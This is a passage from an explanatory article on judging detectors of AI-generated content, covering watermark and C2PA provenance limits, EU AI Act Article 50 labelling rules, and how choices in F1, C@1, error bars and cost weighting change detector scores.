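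Composite inputs can also break the fragile signal, because it depends on the preceding text. If a student pastes an unchanged AI paragraph after their own introduction, the verdict would be "tampered" (or "no watermark", if the student's words dilute the robust signal too much). Testing the paragraph alone would help only if it came from the start of the model's output. "Tampered" therefore means "not the model's complete, unchanged output", which is not evidence of misconduct. The bridge article's first draft shows that "intact" is not evidence of truth either.

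### Records of sources and edits

Software can also attach a signed record to a file. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record, called a manifest, can list the source files ("ingredients") and the editing steps ("actions"). Its digital signature identifies who issued the record, and checking the signature shows whether the file has changed since it was signed.

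Suppose a designer opens a photograph of a street, adds an AI-generated car and crops the result. The manifest can list the photograph as the parent and the car image as a component, and record the opening, placing and cropping as actions. If those images have their own manifests, a viewer can trace the history further back.

The actions can also carry terms from the IPTC vocabulary described earlier. The car's own record could use the term for media created with generative AI, and the finished picture's record could use the term for a composite that includes generated elements. The composite term is the same whether the car fills the frame or takes up only a few pixels, so it can't replace a mask or an AI share.

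If the street photograph has no record, the software can still list it as an ingredient, but its recorded history starts when the designer opened it. The manifest could have a valid signature and describe every later step correctly even if the "photograph" came from an image generator. So a valid record for a composite doesn't show that the origin of every part is known. A missing record also proves little, because taking a screenshot or uploading a file to some websites can remove the record.

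A manifest, like Cocktail's fragile signal, is good evidence that content is unaltered but is easily lost, while a robust watermark is harder to remove but doesn't show whether the content has been altered. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally agree to use both methods, putting signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video and text files such as PDFs. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

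Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens don't need one. A paragraph copied from a chatbot may have a watermark showing that a model contributed to it, but nothing that verifies its wording. The code also encourages companies to record what an AI tool did, such as removing an object. But it recommends combining several operations into one marker, which could lose the order of the edits.

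### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The article has separate rules for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally.

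| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text | standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the input |
| Deployers | label deepfakes | a less intrusive label is enough for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Deployers | label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | text that has had human review or editorial control, if somebody takes editorial responsibility |

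All three duties also have an exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, content still counts as synthetic if it is mixed with human-made material. This is close to the any-part rule, but it exempts minor edits instead of using a threshold τ. An edit goes beyond "standard editing" if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent.

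Assuming the student's sentence about surprising results is part of a longer text, the guidelines exempt correcting "was" to "were" but not changing "surprising" to "unsurprising", which reverses the meaning. The paraphrase "Nobody had expected these findings" is harder to classify. It changes style and structure much more than meaning, and the guidelines exempt minor stylistic polishing but not rewriting that changes all three.

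The Commission also moved the boundary while writing the guidelines. The law firm Covington reported that the draft required marking for AI translations and colourised black-and-white pictures. The final version lists both as minor changes, so labels based on the draft would differ from labels based on the final text in these two cases.

The guidelines took effect only recently. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they were to apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

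#### Why a missing label doesn't show human origin

Suppose a newspaper uses a model to draft an article, has an editor review it and takes responsibility for it. The model's provider must mark the text, but the newspaper doesn't have to label it. An evaluator who used public labels as ground truth would count this article as human-written.

For images, audio and video, the label also depends on context. To count as a deepfake, content must resemble real or plausible people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. This depends on what the audience expects, regardless of what the deployer intended. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake. Heavy AI editing of the background in a news photograph, however, may mislead people about its authenticity. Two composites with the same AI share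 and similar masks can therefore need different labels.

According to the code, the label is meant to inform people about AI's role in the content, not about whether the content is trustworthy.

### Simple or graded labels?

The first draft of the code required deployers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls this requirement "a significant ongoing classification burden". The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) confirms that this taxonomy had been "completely removed" by March 2026.

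The final code, published in June, brought back a similar distinction as an option. Deployers can use a basic "AI" icon, a version that adds "generated" for fully AI-generated content or "modified" for partly altered content, or an equivalent label of their own design. The code sets no minimum or maximum share of AI content for "modified", so a street scene with one added car and a portrait in which AI replaced everything but the face could have the same icon.

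Simple labels are easier to apply consistently than graded ones. A deployer who receives a picture from an agency may know that somebody used AI on it but not how much. Graded labels would also give companies a reason to choose the milder category in doubtful cases. Too much detail can also confuse people, which is why the European Commission's code suggests giving different users different levels of detail.

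In 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on images on Facebook and Instagram, partly based on signals in their metadata. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and explained that minor edits with AI tools had triggered the old label. In September, it moved the label for edited images into a menu but kept it visible on images it identified as AI-generated.

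The metadata could correctly record that an AI tool had contributed to those photographs, but the label "Made with AI" suggested that AI had made the whole picture. "AI info" avoided that suggestion but was less informative, since it didn't distinguish a retouched photograph from a generated one. Moving one of the labels into a menu restored the distinction, but only for people who knew what the label's position meant.

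In user tests for the EU icon, participants in several EU countries found icons with an added word such as "modified" clearer and more noticeable. The code gives no figures, and the study is due to be published later. The tests looked at how people notice and understand a label, so they don't show whether deployers would choose the right one.

Another option is to describe what changed. In a note published with the March draft (European Commission, 2026), the drafters saw promise in labels that open to show what AI had altered, but warned that some deployers would lack the technology. The final code encourages such descriptions and lets deployers label only the AI-written part of a text. It also lets detection tools report the share of AI content and where the changes are.

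A label that describes what changed can prevent misunderstandings that a finer scale would not. For the recording of a real witness over generated gunfire, "background sound generated" would be more useful than "modified". But whoever writes the label has to know what changed, and may not if an ingredient came without a provenance record.

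## How should results on parts be combined into a score?

A detector that labels sentences, pixels or frames produces many results for each item, which evaluators usually reduce to one number. Suppose a test contains three ten-sentence articles, with 0, 2 and 8 AI-generated sentences.

| Article | AI sentences | Flagged | Correctly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
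| C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| All three, pooled | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

The pooled F1 of 0.80 comes from adding up the counts before calculating the score. An evaluator could instead calculate F1 for each article and take the mean, which is 0.51 if article A scores 0 and 0.77 if the evaluator leaves article A out.

On whole articles, the detector classifies two of the three correctly under the any-part rule, because its one false flag makes it label article A "AI". With τ = 0.5, it classifies all three correctly, because neither that flag nor the missed sentence in article B changes the majority in its article.

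### Pooled and per-item averages

Pooling gives every sentence the same weight, so articles with a lot of AI text dominate the score. If the detector had missed both AI sentences in article B, the pooled F1 would fall only from 0.80 to 0.74, but the mean for B and C would fall from 0.77 to 0.44. Pooling suits someone who wants to remove AI sentences from a large collection, while the mean is more informative for an editor who handles one article at a time.

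Averaging can also change which system looks better. IoU and F1 always rank two maps of a single image in the same order, but *DINO-FIL* notes that their averages over many images may rank two systems differently. In its results, a version with 32 retrained layers had a higher mean IoU than one with 12 (0.61 against 0.60) but a lower mean F1 (0.66 against 0.67).

Many image studies then average scores again across datasets. The five test sets in *DINO-FIL* range from 512 to 10,178 images and count equally, so one image in the smallest set has about 20 times the weight of one in the largest. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a guide to scoring mistakes, warns against ignoring how images are grouped, for example when some patients contribute more images than others.

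### Items with no altered part

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct flags, false flags and misses. Article A has no AI sentences, so TP and FN are both 0, and its F1 is 0 whether the detector makes one false flag or ten. If the detector flags nothing, which is the correct result, the formula becomes 0/0 and the evaluator has to choose a value.

| Sentences flagged in article A | Pooled F1 | Mean, A always scores 0 | Mean, A scores 1 if nothing is flagged | Mean without A |
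|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

None of the three means distinguishes one false flag from ten. The pooled score does, but it mixes false alarms on human articles with errors on the other articles. False alarms on unaltered items therefore need separate scores, such as the share of human articles with any flag and the share of all sentences in human articles that the detector flags.

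Two image studies from October 2026 leave unaltered images out of F1 and IoU, but they check for false alarms differently. *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over manipulated images and then over datasets. For real images, it reports how well its program, ForenScope, separates whole real images from manipulated ones, with an average AUROC of 0.935 on eight datasets. But ForenScope makes that judgment separately from its map of edited regions, and a verdict of "real" doesn't clear the map, so the AUROC doesn't measure how often the program marks an edit in an unaltered image.

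*DINO-FIL* reports that its program marked 0.32% of the pixels in 9,081 genuine images and left 97.2% of the images completely unmarked. These figures imply that the false marks were all in about 255 images and covered 11% of each on average. A user would therefore see a few pictures with large false regions, even though the overall pixel rate is only 0.32%.

The formula in *DINO-FIL* adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Under this formula, a correctly blank map for a genuine image would score 0, so it was sensible to exclude genuine images. *OCBI* avoids the problem because every image in its test sets contains an edit.

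Dou and colleagues also discarded edits that covered less than 0.5% of the image. A per-image average counts a tiny edit as much as a large one, so discarding the tiny ones probably raises the scores.

Contests have similar rules. The IJCAI 2025 deepfake workshop calculated localization scores only on fake samples, as the US standards institute, NIST, does in its media forensics evaluations. In an example from NIST's 2022 evaluation plan, a system submits a map for an unaltered image and the score is "N/A" (NIST, 2022). A system can therefore mark areas as altered in every genuine image without lowering its localization score.

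### Unscored zones and partial credit

Annotators and software often disagree about exactly where an edit ends, so NIST's plan for its 2019 evaluation (NIST, 2018) leaves a band around the edge unscored. The scoring software counts pixels inside a shrunken copy of the true mask as altered and pixels outside an enlarged copy as unaltered.

The same idea works for sentences. Suppose the AI sentences in article C are 3 to 10, and the detector flags 2 to 9. Ignoring one sentence on each side of the boundary between 2 and 3 excludes both from scoring. This removes the false flag on sentence 2 and raises the article's F1 from 0.88 to 0.92.

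Suppose the AI sentences in article B are 5 and 6. The zones around the two boundaries cover sentences 4 to 7, so no AI sentence is left to score. A zone wide enough to ignore small errors on long passages can exclude short passages entirely. It also lets a system mark every passage slightly too wide without losing points. In article C, flagging sentences 2 to 10 would now give a perfect score.

#### When overmarking pays

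F1 rewards some overmarking. Let *N* be the number of flagged sentences plus the number of AI sentences, so that F1 = 2TP/*N*. If a system flags one more sentence, which has probability *p* of being AI, the expected score becomes 2(TP + *p*)/(*N* + 1). This is higher than before whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. A system with a pooled F1 of 0.80 therefore raises its expected score by flagging any sentence with more than a 40% chance of being AI. For a weak system with an F1 of 0.20, the threshold is 10%.

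Partial credit strengthens this incentive. If an evaluator counts a sentence written jointly by a person and a model as half AI, flagging it earns half a correct flag. Flagging a sentence lowers F1 only if the credit it earns is less than half the current F1. Half of F1 can't exceed 0.5, so flagging a mixed sentence never lowers the score. A system that flags every mixed sentence would score higher than one that leaves some unflagged, although either choice is half right.

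NIST's 2019 plan includes NMM, which subtracts the missed and falsely marked pixels from the correctly marked ones and divides by the number of altered pixels. Its minimum is −1. The plan also uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true and predicted maps. When both are applied to the sentences of article C, without an unscored zone, overmarking improves the score on one measure but not on the other.

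| Article C | F1 | NMM | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| A program that flags all ten sentences | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 |

The detector ranks first only under MCC. Flagging everything scores badly on article B under all three measures, but under NMM it does no worse than flagging nothing, because both score −1. Since NIST doesn't score maps of unaltered images, a system never gets a lower NMM score for marking something than for marking nothing.

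The 2022 plan uses only MCC, which removes this incentive but creates a smaller inconsistency. A blank map of an altered image scores 0 and a missing map scores −1, even though the plan also says that a missing map counts as empty.

### Abstention and C@1

A detector can also decline to answer when the evidence is weak. NIST's 2019 plan allowed systems to opt out of whole images or of chosen pixels. For images, NIST would report the share a system answered, its performance on those images, and its performance on the full set, where an opt-out counts as a confidence of 0 that the image was manipulated. The plan protects less against selective answering on pixels, because it doesn't score opted-out pixels and its response rate counts only images. A system could therefore answer only for the few pixels it was sure of. The form for the 2022 evaluation leaves the pixel option blank.

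C@1 combines accuracy and abstention in a single number. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, developed it for reading tests, where they wanted a system to leave a question blank rather than answer it wrongly. If a system gives *c* correct answers to *n* questions and leaves *u* blank, then

C@1 = (*c* + *u* × *c*/*n*) / *n*.

C@1 gives each blank credit equal to the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. In a 2009 contest with 500 questions, one system gave 237 correct answers and 156 wrong ones and left 107 blank, while another gave 236 correct answers and 264 wrong ones. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but the first had a C@1 score of 0.58 and the second 0.47.

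The three articles contain 30 sentences, and the detector labels 26 of them correctly. The other rows show systems that abstain in different ways.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy on answers given | C@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Abstains on the detector's four errors | 26 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Answers only its surest sentence | 1 | 0 | 29 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
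| Abstains on all ten AI sentences | 20 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Accuracy on the answers given is easy to exploit, since a system can get a perfect score by giving one safe answer and leaving the rest blank. C@1 prevents this, but the system in the last row still scores higher than the detector without ever identifying an AI sentence, because c@1 gives it credit for blanks based on its correct answers on human sentences.

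PAN uses C@1 in its 2026 contest and counts a score of exactly 0.5 as a non-answer. It also reports F0.5u, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight and treats non-answers as misses. The system in the last row would score 0 on F0.5u.

PAN describes C@1 as scoring each non-answer at the average accuracy of the answered cases. Taken literally, that would make C@1 equal to accuracy on the answered cases alone, a version that Peñas and Rodrigo considered and rejected. An evaluator should check which formula the scoring software uses.

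Peñas and Rodrigo also rejected giving half a point for every unanswered question, because that ignores how well the system does when it answers. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss also earns half a point on average, so a system can expect to score at least as well by always guessing as by abstaining.

### Thirty sentences are not thirty observations

Sentences in one article share a topic, a writer and often a model. If the detector misclassifies one sentence by an unusual writer, it will probably misclassify others. So 30 sentences from one article provide less information than 30 from different articles, and error bars that treat them as independent are usually too narrow.

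The design effect measures the loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the average number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten sentences per article and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 30 sentences carry about as much information as eight independent ones, or three if ρ were 1.

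The effect can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and grouping them by passage gave 1.34. Miller's formula for the grouped version is

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the errors cluster, the products tend to be positive and the standard error grows.

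#### Resampling whole items

The formula is for averages such as accuracy. For pooled F1, an evaluator can use a bootstrap, which builds new test sets by sampling at random from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculates the score on each. The bootstrap must sample whole articles, with all their sentences.

With three articles there are only 27 possible draws. Drawing article A three times gives an F1 of 0, and drawing article C three times gives 0.88. The middle 95% of the results runs from 0 to 0.88. Drawing single sentences instead of whole articles would give an interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.95, which is far too optimistic about how the detector would do on other articles.

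Speech and dialogue researchers already resample by group. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples whole speakers rather than frames, and it keeps each speaker's recordings in a single split so that a detector can't succeed by memorising a voice. *When Text Misleads* (2026) resamples dialogues together with all their questions, and notes that the resulting intervals don't cover uncertainty about how the benchmark was built or labelled. This limit matters for composite inputs because resampling can't show how results would change under a different τ. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for resampling by group.

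The group to resample is sometimes larger than the item. TGIF2, for example, contains dozens of edited versions of each photograph, so an evaluator should resample photographs rather than individual versions. Likewise, if one student wrote several essays in a test, the evaluator should resample students.

#### Too few items

Even with correct grouping, the standard error is unreliable when there are few groups. For the accuracy of 87% on the three articles, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 6 if the sentences are treated as independent. The figure is smaller only because the three articles happen to have similar error rates. *GYROval* cites a working minimum of about 50 groups and warns that, with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

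Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual confidence interval formulas on simulated data with known true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On small samples of grouped questions, both the simple formulas and those that account for grouping failed. The ordinary bootstrap also did badly on small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which can also handle grouped questions and F-scores.

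This especially affects claims about false alarms. Suppose a detector flags none of 30 human articles by 30 writers. The usual formula gives an FPR of 0% with a standard error of 0, which suggests certainty. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by assuming every rate is equally likely, runs from 0.1% to 11%. The result is therefore compatible with a detector that wrongly flags one in ten human articles.

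#### Comparing two systems

When two detectors process the same articles, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each article, then the error bar for the average difference. Both detectors usually struggle with the same articles, and taking differences removes that shared variation. This halves the variance under Miller's formula if the two detectors' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third because of an arithmetic slip. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes the same comparison with a bootstrap, in which each draw must use the same articles for both detectors.

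### Which errors matter more?

Even a precise score can rank the wrong system higher, because F1 and accuracy don't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose the detector has a loose setting, which flags an article if at least one sentence looks AI-written, and a strict setting, which requires at least two. The loose setting wrongly flags article A, and the strict setting misses article B. Under the any-part rule, each setting is right about two of the three articles.

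Now suppose a larger test finds that the loose setting flags 95% of articles with AI text and 10% of human ones, while the strict setting flags 60% and 1%. Let π be the share of items that contain AI text. The expected cost per item is

(1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + π × miss rate × cost of a miss.

A university that investigates students for misconduct might consider a false accusation 50 times as bad as a missed case. A newsroom that screens articles from freelancers might consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm only takes an editor a few minutes. The table assumes 1,000 items, of which 100 contain AI text at the university and 200 in the newsroom.

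| | Misconduct inquiry | Newsroom screening |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: false alarms / misses | 90 / 5 | 80 / 10 |
| Loose: total cost | 4,505 | 280 |
| Strict: false alarms / misses | 9 / 40 | 8 / 80 |
| Strict: total cost | 490 | 1,608 |

The university should use the strict setting and the newsroom the loose one. Even with the strict setting, 9 of the 69 flags are wrong, so a flag could at most be a reason to look further. And if the course allows some uses of AI, not all of the other 60 students have broken a rule.

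A different mix of inputs can reverse the choice even if the costs stay the same. If only 1% of the newsroom's articles contained AI text, the loose setting would cost 109 and the strict one 90, because nearly all the loose setting's flags would be false. An evaluator who doesn't know the users' costs or mix can report both error rates at several thresholds, so users can do this calculation themselves. Reporting only one threshold is less useful. For some tasks in its 2019 evaluation, NIST reported the detection rate at an FPR of 5%. That FPR might suit a newsroom, but it would mean 45 false accusations among the university's 900 human essays.

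The consequences of an abstention also determine how to score it. In the newsroom, "undecided" sends the article to an editor, so it has the same consequence as a flag. At the university, it should lead to no action, so it is equivalent to a verdict of "human". The c@1 measure gives abstentions the same credit in both settings.

The detector in *DINO-FIL* marked at least one pixel in 2.8% of genuine images. The effect of that error rate depends on the mix of genuine and edited images. If a picture desk ran the detector on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 had an inpainted region, it would mark about 278 genuine ones. Even if it found all 100 edits, nearly three quarters of the marked photographs would be genuine. An editor could check 378 pictures by eye, but an agency that automatically dropped every photographer with a marked picture would mostly be punishing honest ones.
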